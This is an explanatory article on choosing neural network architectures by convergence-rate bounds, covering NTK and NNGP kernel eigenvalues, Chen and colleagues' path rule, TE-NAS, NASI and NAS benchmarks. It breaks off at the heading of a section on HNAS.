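# Choosing neural network architectures by convergence-rate bounds, and the risk of optimising a proxy

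## What a convergence-rate bound is and how architectures are compared

Neural architecture search is the branch of machine learning that automates the design of neural networks. A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers called weights, which training adjusts using examples. The network's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect, stays fixed during training. A search procedure searches a set of candidate architectures, called the search space, for one that will be accurate after training.

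The obvious way to compare candidate architectures is to train them all, which takes a lot of compute. In the early 2020s, several researchers looked for quantities they could compute without any training, and some took theirs from theorems about how fast training reduces a network's error. Such a theorem gives a convergence-rate bound, which is a proved limit on how slowly the training error can fall with each step, under stated assumptions. If the bound depends on the network's wiring, researchers can calculate it for each candidate and rank the candidates by the results.

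### An architecture as a graph

*Deep Architecture Connectivity Matters for Its Convergence* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) represents an architecture as a directed graph with no loops. The nodes are feature maps, the arrays of numbers that the network computes from an input at successive stages. The edge from one node to a later one can be a learned layer (a matrix of weights followed by a fixed non-linear function), a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged and has nothing to learn), or absent. Where several edges lead into a node, the network adds their outputs.

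A network with four nodes, numbered 0 (the input) to 3 (the output), has six possible forward edges: 0→1, 0→2, 0→3, 1→2, 1→3 and 2→3. If 0→1, 1→2 and 2→3 are learned layers and the other edges are absent, the network is a chain, with one path containing three learned layers. If instead 0→3, 1→3 and 2→3 are learned layers, 0→1 and 1→2 are skip connections, and 0→2 is absent, the network has three paths with one learned layer each. At equal width the two networks have the same number of weights, but a bound that depends on paths can distinguish them.

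Even this toy graph allows 3^6 = 729 combinations. In practice, researchers usually keep the graph small, call it a cell, and stack copies of it inside a fixed skeleton, so the search only has to choose the cell.

### Why nobody trains every candidate

*Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives typical training times for NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of 15,625 small image classifiers. Training one classifier on a graphics processor (GPU) takes about 0.7 hours for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and about 4 hours for a scaled-down version of the larger ImageNet dataset. At those rates, a single GPU would take about 15 months to train all the classifiers once on CIFAR-10 and about seven years on the ImageNet version.

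A search space of 15,625 architectures is small. In *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) counted 242 billion possible cells in the DARTS space and roughly 7 × 10^16 in the NASNet space, though many are duplicates. Search procedures therefore train only a sample of the architectures, and early procedures trained a very large sample. Chen and colleagues list 2,000 GPU days for the search that produced the NASNet-A network and 3,150 for AmoebaNet-C.

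Later procedures need far less computation. Many of them train one big network that contains all the candidates, which share its weights. PC-DARTS, one such method, needs 0.1 GPU days in the same list. But this shortcut can give very poor results. On NAS-Bench-201, Chen and colleagues report 54.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for DARTS, the method that PC-DARTS builds on, while the best architecture in the space reaches 94.37%.

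Training-free scores remove training from the search, though the chosen architecture must still be trained at the end. Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023) survey a dozen such scores in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*. A search with one of them, NAS-WOT, takes 0.0036 GPU days in Chen and colleagues' list, or about five minutes. Li and colleagues argue that a good score should reflect how complicated a function the network can represent, how well it will do on new data, and how quickly it trains. They find that most existing scores address only one of these three properties. Convergence-rate bounds address how quickly the network trains.

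### Gradient descent and linear convergence

Gradient descent trains a network in small steps. At each step, it calculates how the training error would change with each weight, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a bound of the kind that architecture rules later took up. It covers a network with one hidden layer and squared error, meaning the sum over the training examples of the squared gap between output and label. With high probability over the random starting weights,

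error after k steps ≤ (1 − ηλ/2)^k × error at the start.

Here λ is a positive number that depends on the network and the training inputs. Chen and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for networks whose paths branch and rejoin.

Suppose two networks train at the same learning rate, η = 0.1, and that λ is 0.4 for the first and 2 for the second. The bound shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per step for the first network and 0.90 for the second. After 50 steps, it guarantees that at most 36% of the initial error remains in the first network and at most about 0.5% in the second. Guaranteeing a fall to 1% of the initial error takes 228 steps for the first and 44 for the second. Mathematicians call this exponential decay "linear convergence" because the logarithm of the bound falls along a straight line.

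The bound is an upper limit on the error. The network with λ = 0.4 may train much faster than its bound guarantees, and could even train faster than the other network, without contradicting the theorem. Ranking architectures by λ therefore ranks their guarantees, and whether their actual training speeds follow the same order has to be tested by experiment.

The comparison also depends on giving both networks the same learning rate. Du and colleagues' theorem holds only for learning rates up to a limit proportional to λ. If each network were trained at its own limit, ηλ would grow with the square of λ, and the second network's advantage per step would be about 25-fold instead of fivefold. Chen and colleagues fix one small learning rate for all architectures, partly because popular benchmarks also use one training setting for every architecture.

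The bound assumes that no two training inputs are parallel (exact multiples of each other), which real datasets mostly satisfy. It also requires a very wide hidden layer, with a number of neurons that grows as n^6/λ^4 for n training examples. For a thousand examples, n^6 alone is 10^18. Du and colleagues used simple inequalities to keep the proof clean and expected that others could reduce the required width.

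These bounds apply to error on the training examples. Du and colleagues start from a known experiment in which networks reached zero training error even after the experimenters replaced the true labels with random ones. Random labels contain no general pattern to learn, so fitting the training set is not by itself evidence of accuracy on new data.

In statistics, "convergence rate" usually describes how the error of an estimate falls as the amount of data grows. Most of the selection rules discussed here instead concern convergence over training steps on a fixed dataset.

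### Kernel matrices, eigenvalues and the condition number

The number λ comes from a kernel matrix. For n training examples, this is an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j measures how similarly the network treats examples i and j. Two kernel matrices matter here.

The NNGP kernel (for neural network Gaussian process) compares the features of a very wide untrained network:

K(i, j) = E[X(i) · X(j)].

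X(i) is the suitably scaled feature vector that the network computes for example i just before its output, the dot is the inner product, and E is the average over random draws of the weights. The name comes from a limit theorem, which Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*. Each output of a random network is a sum of many independent terms, so as the width grows, the outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, and the kernel gives its covariances. They also show how to compute the kernel without training, by calculating each layer's table from the previous one. The wiring enters the calculation through skip connections, each of which adds a multiple of the earlier table to the new one.

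The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, compares gradients:

Θ(i, j) = ∇f(i) · ∇f(j).

The vector ∇f(i) lists how much the output on example i changes with each weight. If Θ(i, j) is large, a training step that corrects the output on example j also changes the output on example i. The λ in Du and colleagues' theorem belongs to a kernel of this type, whereas Chen and colleagues use the NNGP kernel. For a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, Bahri and colleagues write the NTK as a sum of two parts. The first comes from training the output weights and is the NNGP kernel in the wide limit. The second comes from training the hidden layer. Adding the second part cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, so a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the NNGP kernel also holds for the NTK.

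An eigenvalue measures how strongly a matrix scales vectors in one particular direction. Suppose the kernel for two training examples has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 off it, because the network treats the examples rather similarly. Its eigenvalues are 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The larger one governs how fast the network learns what the two labels have in common, and the smaller one, λ, governs how fast it learns the difference between them. If one example is a photograph of a cat and the other of a dog, the difference is what matters, and the network learns it more slowly. As the examples become more alike, the off-diagonal entry approaches 1, so λ approaches 0 and the guarantee becomes worthless.

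According to Li and colleagues, the share a very wide network has learned in each direction after t steps is 1 − e^(−ηλt), where λ is that direction's eigenvalue. With η = 0.1 and ten steps, the network in the example has learned about 80% of the common part and 33% of the difference. The smallest eigenvalue therefore limits the guaranteed speed of training as a whole.

The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest:

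κ = λmax / λmin.

In the example it is 4. It matters because the learning rate η also has an upper limit. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, one step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ, so the error grows if ηλ exceeds 2. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits η, and the smallest determines how long the slowest direction takes under that limit.

Ranking networks by highest smallest eigenvalue can give the opposite order from ranking them by lowest condition number. For example, if one network's kernel has eigenvalues 0.4 and 1.6 and another's has 2 and 20, the second network's slowest direction converges five times faster at a common small learning rate. If each network instead gets a learning rate of 1/λmax, the first converges faster, because its slowest direction keeps 75% of its error per step, against 90% for the second. The appropriate score depends on how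 people will set the learning rate, which is already fixed in a benchmark that uses one training recipe for every network.

All of this assumes that the kernel stays constant during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022) explains that this holds in the limit of infinite width if the weights are scaled in a particular way, but not under the scaling that practitioners normally use.

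### The benchmarks

To test a score, researchers need a search space in which somebody has already trained the candidates. Three collections recur.

Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, trained every possible cell with the four-node graph described above. Each of the six edges takes one of five operations: nothing, a skip connection, a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution or 3×3 average pooling. (A convolution is a learned filter that slides across the image; pooling averages neighbouring values and has no learned weights.) There are therefore 5^6 = 15,625 architectures. Each was trained in the same way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet, for 200 passes through the training data, with the learning rate falling from 0.1 to 0. The collection records loss and accuracy after every pass, so it shows how fast each network trained as well as its final results.

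In *NATS-Bench* (2020), Dong, Liu and colleagues extended the collection and counted only about 6,500 distinct architectures, because different edge labels can produce the same computation. They also supply results from a 12-pass training recipe, which they consider too short for ranking the architectures.

*NAS-Bench-101* is older and larger. It puts the operations on the nodes instead of the edges and allows at most seven nodes and nine edges, which leaves about 423,000 distinct architectures. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained each one on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four training lengths. They used the same settings throughout, chosen for their average accuracy on 50 random architectures. The work took more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Most of the architectures had accuracy above 90%. The best reached 94.32%, and eleven others were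 within two standard errors of it, so the ranking of the top architectures is partly noise.

The NDS (network design spaces) collections, from Radosavovic and colleagues, are samples because the spaces are far too big to evaluate in full. They include networks from the NASNet, Amoeba, PNAS, ENAS and DARTS spaces, all of which researchers had built for actual searches. *Generic Neural Architecture Search via Regression* (2021) counts 11 spaces in the full set. Sampling takes fairly little compute, around 250 GPU hours for 500 CIFAR networks. But because the collections are only samples, nobody knows the best architecture in each space, only the best one sampled.

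### Rank correlation and top-100 recovery

With a benchmark in hand there are two common ways to grade a score. Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same architectures, one by the score and one by trained accuracy. It runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The usual version is Spearman's. For N architectures without ties, with d the difference between an architecture's two ranks,

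ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N(N² − 1)).

Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, report Spearman correlations for 13 training-free scores on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10. They range from −0.27 to 0.78.

Top-100 recovery measures something closer to what a searcher wants. Each method has a budget of, say, 200 architectures to train, and is graded on the share of the space's true 100 best that are among them. A training-free score selects the 200 architectures it ranks highest. Picking 200 at random from 15,625 should catch 1.28% of the top 100 on average, and Touayouch and colleagues measured 1.4%. Methods need equal budgets for a fair comparison. When Radosavovic and colleagues drew 100 and then 1,000 networks at random from the same space, the best network in the larger draw beat the best in the smaller one 90% of the time.

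A score can have a nearly perfect rank correlation and still miss all the best architectures. Suppose a score orders NAS-Bench-201 perfectly, except that it moves the 100 best architectures down to places 201 to 300 and the next 200 up to fill the gap. By the formula above, its rank correlation is still about 0.99999, but its top-100 recovery with a budget of 200 is zero. The top 100 make up less than 1% of the space, so rank correlation mostly reflects the ordering of architectures that no one would choose.

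Top-100 recovery has the opposite weakness because it can make small differences look large. Random search with 200 trained networks misses nearly all of the top 100, but in Touayouch and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, its best network was on average only about 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the best in the space. Someone who needs one decent network may not care much how many of the top 100 a search finds.

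### Three positions

People mostly take one of three positions on using convergence-rate bounds to choose an architecture. Some would pick the architecture with the best bound, or the best score derived from one. Others would compare architectures by their accuracy after training, because that is what users need and a bound on training speed is at best indirect evidence of it. The rest would use theory only to discard candidates that look hopeless, and would make the final choice with another test. Chen and colleagues use their own result this way, writing that their method "mainly filters out bad architectures at a coarse level".

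## The case for ranking connection patterns by their convergence bounds

By 2022 several training-free scores tracked accuracy fairly well on the benchmarks, but researchers could rarely explain why one connection pattern scored higher than another. Chen and colleagues complained that the link between these scores and a network's connection pattern was only "empirically observed". They proposed instead to start from a theorem about training speed, work out how the connection pattern changes the key number in it, and compare patterns by that number.

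Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu (2021) had already tried to score the wiring itself. *How Does Topology Influence Gradient Propagation and Model Performance...* defines a measure called NN-Mass, which they used to design versions of MobileNet-v2, a compact image classifier, that were up to 34–40% smaller and lost little accuracy. Chen and colleagues point out that the link between NN-Mass and convergence was again empirical.

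### From two layers to arbitrary wiring

The theorem that Chen and colleagues needed developed from 2018 work on very wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel and showed that it describes training for a finite time when every layer is infinitely wide. Du and colleagues then proved their bound for finite widths and training of any length, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

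Their proof has to get round a circularity. The error shrinks quickly as long as the kernel matrix keeps a reasonably large smallest eigenvalue. The kernel matrix keeps it as long as the weights stay near their random starting values. But the weights stay there only if the error shrinks quickly, because the error is what drives them. Width breaks the circle. For n training examples and m neurons, Du and colleagues show that no neuron's weights travel further than a constant times

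√n × (initial distance between outputs and labels) / (√m × λ).

Using a hundred times as many neurons therefore cuts the distance the weights can move to a tenth. Above a certain width, the weights cannot move far enough to halve the smallest eigenvalue, so the error keeps shrinking at the guaranteed rate. When Du and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random points, the wider ones converged faster and their weights moved less.

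*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) proves a version of this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. However, the theorem requires at least about 2.5 × 10^15 neurons to cover 16 training examples.

A month after the two-layer result, Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the bound to many layers in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*. The bound keeps the form (1 − ηλ/2)^k, but λ now comes from a kernel matrix computed layer by layer. The theory already favoured residual networks, which have a skip connection around each layer, over plain chains, because the width the proof requires grows only polynomially with the number of layers H in a residual network but exponentially in a plain chain.

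The difference between the chain and the residual network comes from how small discrepancies grow across layers. A finite network's kernel matrix never quite matches the infinite-width one, and in a chain each layer can multiply the mismatch by a constant. In the residual network, each learned branch is scaled down by a factor of H, the number of layers, so each layer multiplies the mismatch by only 1 + c/H for some constant c. If the chain's constant is 2 and c is 1, then after 50 layers the mismatch has grown about 10^15-fold in the chain and 2.7-fold in the residual network.

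The theorem agreed with engineers' experience that very deep networks train better with skip connections. But according to a footnote in the same paper, the exponential growth comes from the analysis, and plain chains may not need it. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) supported this in the same month. Its theorem covers ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and requires a width that is only polynomial in depth even for a plain chain, though the polynomial is very large (n^30 × H^30). A gap between two bounds can therefore come from the proofs rather than the networks. A ranking of architectures by their bounds should at least take every bound from the same proof, as Chen and colleagues do.

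Ranking connection patterns by their convergence bounds requires a theorem that covers arbitrary wiring. Zhu, Liu and Belkin (2022) prove part of it in *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture*. They show that when a network wired as any loop-free graph becomes very wide, its output is close to a linear function of its weights, so its NTK hardly changes during training. Fast convergence also requires the NTK's smallest eigenvalue to start above zero. They prove this for a single training example and leave larger training sets to future work.

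Chen and colleagues' theorem covers a network wired as a loop-free graph, with P paths from input to output, trained on N examples with squared error. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the NNGP kernel at the last node. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate η is small enough, at most a fraction (1 − ηλ/2)^k of the initial error remains after k steps.

A companion lemma shows that λ is positive if no two inputs are parallel and the activation function is analytic (a strong form of smoothness) but not a polynomial. Chen and colleagues use ReLU in their worked examples, but ReLU is not analytic.

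The proof follows the one for deep networks. At the start of training, the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for the edges into the last node is at least three quarters of λ. Training shifts that kernel by at most a quarter of λ, so the eigenvalue stays at or above half of λ, and a small learning rate keeps the remaining terms from invalidating the bound. Chen and colleagues state the result through the NNGP kernel because every wiring starts from the same kernel matrix, computed from the raw inputs, and they can track how each connection changes it.

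The two conditions also depend on the wiring. The required width grows with (NP)^4/λ^4, so doubling the number of paths can require 16 times the width if λ stays the same. The largest permitted learning rate is proportional to λ/(NP)^2, so it falls as the number of paths grows. Chen and colleagues give every architecture the same small learning rate η, so the guarantees differ only through λ.

### How the wiring changes the kernel matrix

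Suppose every input has length 1. The kernel matrix of the raw inputs then has 1s on the diagonal, and each entry off the diagonal is the correlation ρ between two inputs. To find the kernel matrix at the output, Chen and colleagues need to know what happens at a learned layer, a skip connection, and a node where several edges meet.

A learned layer with ReLU leaves the diagonal alone and replaces each ρ with

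f(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π.

The formula is an average over random weights. The weights turn the two inputs into pairs of normally distributed numbers with correlation ρ, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. f(ρ) is the average product of the resulting pairs, scaled so that the diagonal stays at 1. Two uncorrelated inputs have ρ = 0, and f(0) = 1/π, or about 0.318. Their features overlap even though the inputs did not, because no feature is negative after ReLU. For any ρ from 0 up to 1, f(ρ) is larger than ρ, so every learned layer makes two examples more alike. Applying f twice, written f², gives f²(0) ≈ 0.494, and applying it three times gives f³(0) ≈ 0.605.

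A skip connection passes the kernel matrix on unchanged. Where several edges meet, their matrices add up. The exact sum has another term, because ReLU features have a positive average. Chen and colleagues drop this term on the grounds that it adds the same constant to every entry. In a two-by-two matrix with equal diagonal entries, such a constant doesn't change the smallest eigenvalue, which is the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries.

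After a sum the diagonal is no longer 1, but ReLU handles this easily: doubling the whole matrix before a learned layer simply doubles the result. In their notation, f(2f(K)) = 2f²(K). By the last node, each path has contributed 1 to the diagonal, which therefore equals P. A path with d learned layers has contributed f^d(ρ) to the off-diagonal entry. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule for the whole graph:

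λ ≤ P − Σ f^(d_p)(ρ),

where the sum runs over the P paths and d_p is the number of learned layers on path p. This holds for every pair of training examples, so the most similar pair sets the tightest limit.

The rule uses "≤" because the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix cannot exceed that of any two-by-two block inside it. With two training examples, the block is the whole matrix, so the rule gives λ exactly. With thousands, it gives only an upper bound, and the true λ may be much lower. The theorem therefore cannot give a good guarantee when the rule's value is low, but it might when the value is high.

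Splitting the calculation into separate paths also introduces a small error, unless the matrices that meet before a learned layer are the same or no learned layer follows the meeting point. Suppose a skip connection and a learned layer lead to the same node, and another learned layer follows. For two uncorrelated inputs, working through the graph node by node gives 1.196, while the path rule gives 1.188. An error of under 1% will not matter much when comparing very different networks, but it could reverse a close ranking.

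### Three networks compared

Chen and colleagues apply the rule to a sequential, a parallel and a mixed network, each with four nodes and three learned layers. The sequential network is the chain from the earlier example, and the parallel network is the three-path network from the same example. The mixed network uses all six edges. Edges 0→1, 0→2 and 2→3 are learned layers, and 0→3, 1→2 and 1→3 are skip connections. The four paths through this network contain zero, one, two and two learned layers.

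For two uncorrelated inputs the rule gives:

| Network | Learned layers on each path | Diagonal entry | Off-diagonal entry | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3 | 1 | f³(0) = 0.605 | 0.395 |
| Parallel | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3f(0) = 0.955 | 2.045 |
| Mixed | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 4 | 0 + f(0) + 2f²(0) = 1.306 | 2.694 |

If all three networks use a learning rate of 0.1 and the theorem's other conditions hold, these values guarantee that the error will fall to 1% of its initial level within 231 steps for the sequential network, 43 for the parallel one and 32 for the mixed one.

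More similar inputs lower all three values. For a pair with correlation 0.9, they are about 0.075, 0.271 and 0.355. The order stays the same, and Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for every correlation from 0 up to 1.

Some of the advantage comes from size rather than better wiring. The parallel network adds three sets of features, so its kernel matrix is three times as large as that of a single path, and a larger kernel matrix has much the same effect as a larger learning rate. Dividing each λ by the number of paths removes this effect and leaves 0.395 for the chain, 0.682 for the parallel network and 0.673 for the mixed one. The chain is still clearly the slowest, but the other two are almost level, with the parallel network slightly ahead.

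If each network trained at the theorem's limit on the learning rate, the guaranteed progress per step would be proportional to (λ/P)², and the parallel network would again come out just ahead of the mixed one. The ranking of those two therefore depends on using the same learning rate for every network. An engineer who tunes the learning rate for each network should put little weight on that ranking.

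The rule can also rank networks that Chen and colleagues did not single out. There are 20 ways to fill the six edges with three learned layers and three skip connections. For two uncorrelated inputs, the rule gives them values from about 2.55 to 3.05. The mixed network has a value of 2.69, and only one wiring scores lower. Four wirings tie for the highest value, including the one with learned layers on 0→2, 0→3 and 1→3. This range is narrow compared with the gap between any of these networks and the chain, so the rule separates good wirings from each other much less sharply than from a bad one.

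In all these comparisons, Chen and colleagues keep the number of learned layers at three so that the networks have equal numbers of weights. The rule would make little sense otherwise. A graph whose six edges were all skip connections would have four paths with no learned layers and so a λ of 4, the highest possible for a four-node graph, even though it would only multiply its input by a constant.

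### The speed test

Chen and colleagues built the three networks with fully connected layers 1,024 neurons wide. They trained each one three times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of images, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 10^-5. They left out momentum, weight decay, data augmentation and learning-rate changes, all of which could have made the comparison less clear.

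Training accuracy rose fastest in the mixed network, followed by the parallel and then the sequential network, as the bounds predict. On CIFAR-10, the parallel network led the sequential one for most of the early epochs (passes through the training data), but the sequential network ended slightly ahead. The theorem allows this, but an architect who chose between those two by their bounds would have ended that run with slightly lower training accuracy.

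This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin. Three networks can finish in only six orders, and the sequential network's slow start was easy to predict because its bound was far worse than the others'. It was harder to predict that the mixed network would beat the parallel one, but size could also explain that result, since all three trained at one learning rate. Repeating the test with a separately tuned learning rate for each network would show how much of the mixed network's lead comes from its connection pattern.

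In a larger test, reported in an appendix, Chen and colleagues sampled 408 networks from the four-node space and counted how many epochs each needed to reach 80% training accuracy. They report that wide, shallow networks got there sooner, which fits a rule that rewards many paths with few learned layers on each. In the caption to their plot, however, they describe slow convergence at both extremes of depth and width. They also grouped the networks by effective depth and effective width, two summary measures of the wiring, rather than by the bound itself. The experiment therefore supports the general tendency but does not directly test whether the bound ranks the 408 networks correctly.

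### Why a bound might be worth having

Choosing an architecture by its convergence-rate bound is attractive because it takes little compute, gives a reason for the choice, and does not depend on a particular training recipe.

The easiest advantage to show is how little computation the path rule needs. On NAS-Bench-201, Chen and colleagues list about 10,900 GPU seconds (three hours) for a search with the simpler version of DARTS, which trains a shared network, and 1,558 GPU seconds for TE-NAS, a training-free method. The path rule needs no GPU, images or weights. A four-node graph has at most four paths, so a person can score the graph with a calculator. If a computer took a microsecond per cell, it could score all 242 billion cells in the DARTS space in under three days.

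But the saving is large only compared with training. NAS-WOT's search on NAS-Bench-201 takes only 30 GPU seconds, and few people would accept a worse architecture to save half a minute. A rule based on bounds is worth using alone only if it chooses about as well as the other fast scores or is useful in some other way.

The better argument for ranking by bounds is that they offer an explanation. The path rule shows how and why a change in the wiring changes the bound. Each learned layer makes examples more alike, which slows down learning the differences between them. Replacing a learned layer with a skip connection removes one round of this from every path through that edge. Adding a path always raises the upper bound on λ, and shorter paths raise it more. A designer can apply this reasoning to a graph that nobody has built yet. A correlation measured on NAS-Bench-201 is much less useful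 there because it may not hold in a new search space.

Researchers still use this kind of reasoning to justify designs. *Joint Tensor-Train Parameterization for Efficient and Expressive Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) presents TensorGuide, a design for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that tune a large trained model to a new task. The paper uses the NTK as theoretical support, on the grounds that a large smallest eigenvalue goes with fast and stable training. *GAC-PINN* (2026) feeds Fourier features (sines and cosines of the inputs) to networks that learn to satisfy the equations of a physical system. Its stated motivation is that these networks are slow to learn rapidly varying patterns, which correspond to small eigenvalues. In both cases the theory suggests what to change, but neither paper needs the eigenvalues to rank thousands of candidates correctly, which is harder.

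The adapter paper also associates large eigenvalues with better performance on new data, which the convergence theorems do not cover. In their work on deep networks, Du and colleagues list the error on new data as an open problem.

One argument for ranking by bounds is that benchmark rankings depend on the training recipe. An accuracy in NAS-Bench-201 doesn't reflect how well the architecture would do with other settings, and stopping the training earlier can change the ranking. With the bounds, the network with the larger λ has the better guarantee at any shared learning rate within the theorem's limits and after any number of steps. Someone who expects the recipe to change, or has not chosen one yet, might reasonably prefer to rank by λ, which does not depend on it.

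But the bound also assumes a particular training setup: squared error and gradient descent on the full training set, with a small learning rate shared by all the candidates. Most people who train image classifiers use a different loss, random batches and much larger learning rates. Even in Chen and colleagues' test, which stayed close to the theorem's setting, the sequential and parallel networks swapped ranks on CIFAR-10 during training, although the order of their bounds is fixed.

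## Other scores derived from the theory of training

The path rule uses only a network's wiring, and it compares networks trained at the same small learning rate. Other researchers took different quantities from the same theory and measured them on untrained networks. These scores reflect details that the path rule ignores, such as the type of convolution on each edge, but most rely on assumptions that the convergence theorems do not cover.

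### TE-NAS and the condition number

Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, proposed TE-NAS, which judges how easily a network trains by the condition number κ of its NTK. They start from the formula for very wide networks, where the share learned in a direction with eigenvalue λ after t steps is 1 − e^(−ηλt). Suppose each network trains at the largest learning rate that keeps it stable, about 2/λmax. In the slowest direction, the formula becomes

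share learned after t steps = 1 − e^(−2t × λmin/λmax) = 1 − e^(−2t/κ).

The speed no longer depends on the learning rate, only on 1/κ. After ten steps, a network with κ = 4 has learned 99% of its slowest direction, and one with κ = 100 has learned 18%.

Chen, Gong and Wang cite this stability limit as a hypothesis for real networks. The derivation also assumes that each network trains at its own limit, but they tested the score on NAS-Bench-201, which trains every network with the same recipe. This is a reason to use the smallest eigenvalue rather than κ.

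They measure κ on 32 training images, with three random draws of the weights. The condition number of part of a kernel matrix cannot exceed that of the whole matrix, so 32 images give only a lower bound on κ for the full training set.

A network can train quickly and still be too simple for its task. TE-NAS therefore adds a second score that measures how complicated a function the network can represent. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and each piece corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive neurons. With one input and three hidden neurons, for example, its graph can bend at no more than three points, so it has at most four straight pieces. TE-NAS passes 5,000 images through the untrained network and counts the distinct patterns. This count has no connection to the convergence theorems.

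The paper measures how well each score agrees with test accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is −0.42 for κ and 0.5 for the number of linear regions. In pairs without ties, the network with the lower κ is more accurate about 71% of the time, and the network with more linear regions is more accurate about 75% of the time.

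TE-NAS starts its search with a network that has every allowed operation on every edge. In each round it measures how removing each operation would change κ and the region count, ranks the operations by each change, adds the two ranks, and deletes the least useful operation on each edge. On NAS-Bench-201 this takes 84 evaluations, against 15,625 for scoring every cell. In the DARTS space, the search took 0.05 GPU days on CIFAR-10 and found a network with 2.63% test error. On ImageNet it took four GPU hours and found a network with 24.5% error, while PC-DARTS took 3.8 GPU days to reach 24.2%.

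When Chen, Gong and Wang searched NAS-Bench-201 for CIFAR-100, κ, the score derived from convergence theory, was a weaker guide than the region count but a useful supplement to it. The chosen networks averaged 69.25% accuracy with κ alone, 70.48% with the region count alone, and 71.24% with both.

Wide, shallow cells also do best on both scores. Chen, Gong and Wang found this by sampling 20,000 cells from the DARTS space and comparing the scores with each cell's depth (the number of connections on its longest path) and width (the number of edges linking its intermediate nodes directly to the inputs). The path rule ranks such cells highly too, because it gives better scores to cells with many short paths.

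Chen, Gong and Wang acknowledge in an appendix to their paper that neither score measures how well a network will do on new data. They think the scores work anyway because training and test accuracy are correlated on NAS-Bench-201, perhaps because its designers left out networks that overfit badly. The argument would fail in a search space where the two are not correlated.

A follow-up by Chen, Gong and colleagues (2021), *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics*, adds a third score, which measures the error in predicting the labels of held-out images using part of the NTK. Adding this score to TE-NAS raised the average accuracy of the chosen architectures from 42.38% to 44.11% on the reduced ImageNet, but only from 93.90% to 93.94% on CIFAR-10. The follow-up also reports a tau of −0.59 for κ on NAS-Bench-201, compared with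 −0.42 in the first paper. This difference suggests that the correlation depends a good deal on how one measures κ.

### NASI and the average eigenvalue

The smallest eigenvalue is awkward to estimate. Shu, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *NASI*, use the average eigenvalue instead. For a very wide network trained on n examples with c outputs, they prove that from the first step onward

training loss ≤ n × c² × (1 − ηλ̄) + ε,

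where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue of the NTK and ε vanishes as the width grows. A larger λ̄ gives a lower bound on the right-hand side, so NASI looks for networks with a large λ̄.

The average is convenient because it needs only the trace, the sum of the entries on the kernel matrix's diagonal. Each of those entries is the squared length of a gradient, so the trace measures how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the weights. But it leaves out the off-diagonal entries, and the path rule explains why wiring matters entirely through those entries. A kernel with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4 has the same average as one with 1.99 and 0.01, although training with the second is 40 times slower along its slowest direction at the same learning rate.

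The bound is also extremely loose. The theorem assumes that outputs and labels lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can never exceed c. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, the bound improves on that trivial limit only if ηλ̄ is above 0.999998. It also doesn't depend on how long training lasts. A bound this weak could still rank networks usefully, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

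NASI takes several more steps that the theorem doesn't justify:

- It uses training loss as a stand-in for validation loss, on the grounds that the two are generally closely related.
- It replaces the trace with the squared length of the average loss gradient on one batch of images. This comes from a chain of lower bounds, and lower bounds need not preserve a ranking.
- It puts a ceiling on the score, because the theorem requires ηλmax to be below 1. The ceiling only keeps the average eigenvalue below 1/η, and the largest can still be above it.

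NASI still found good networks in the DARTS space. The search took 0.24 GPU hours, and the networks had 2.79% or 2.90% error on CIFAR-10, depending on how NASI set the ceiling. TE-NAS's network had 2.83% error under the same training settings.

Shu, Cai and colleagues repeated the search with random labels, and with random noise in place of the photographs. The error was 2.95% with the real data, 2.90% with random labels and 2.97% with random images, and these differences are within the spread between runs. They present this as an advantage, because an architecture found on one dataset should transfer to another, and they prove that the trace hardly depends on the data when the inputs have many dimensions. But it also means that NASI cannot be used to choose a network for a particular task. Any advantage it finds must apply to image classifiers in general, or at least to those in the DARTS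 space.

### HNAS and a bound on test error

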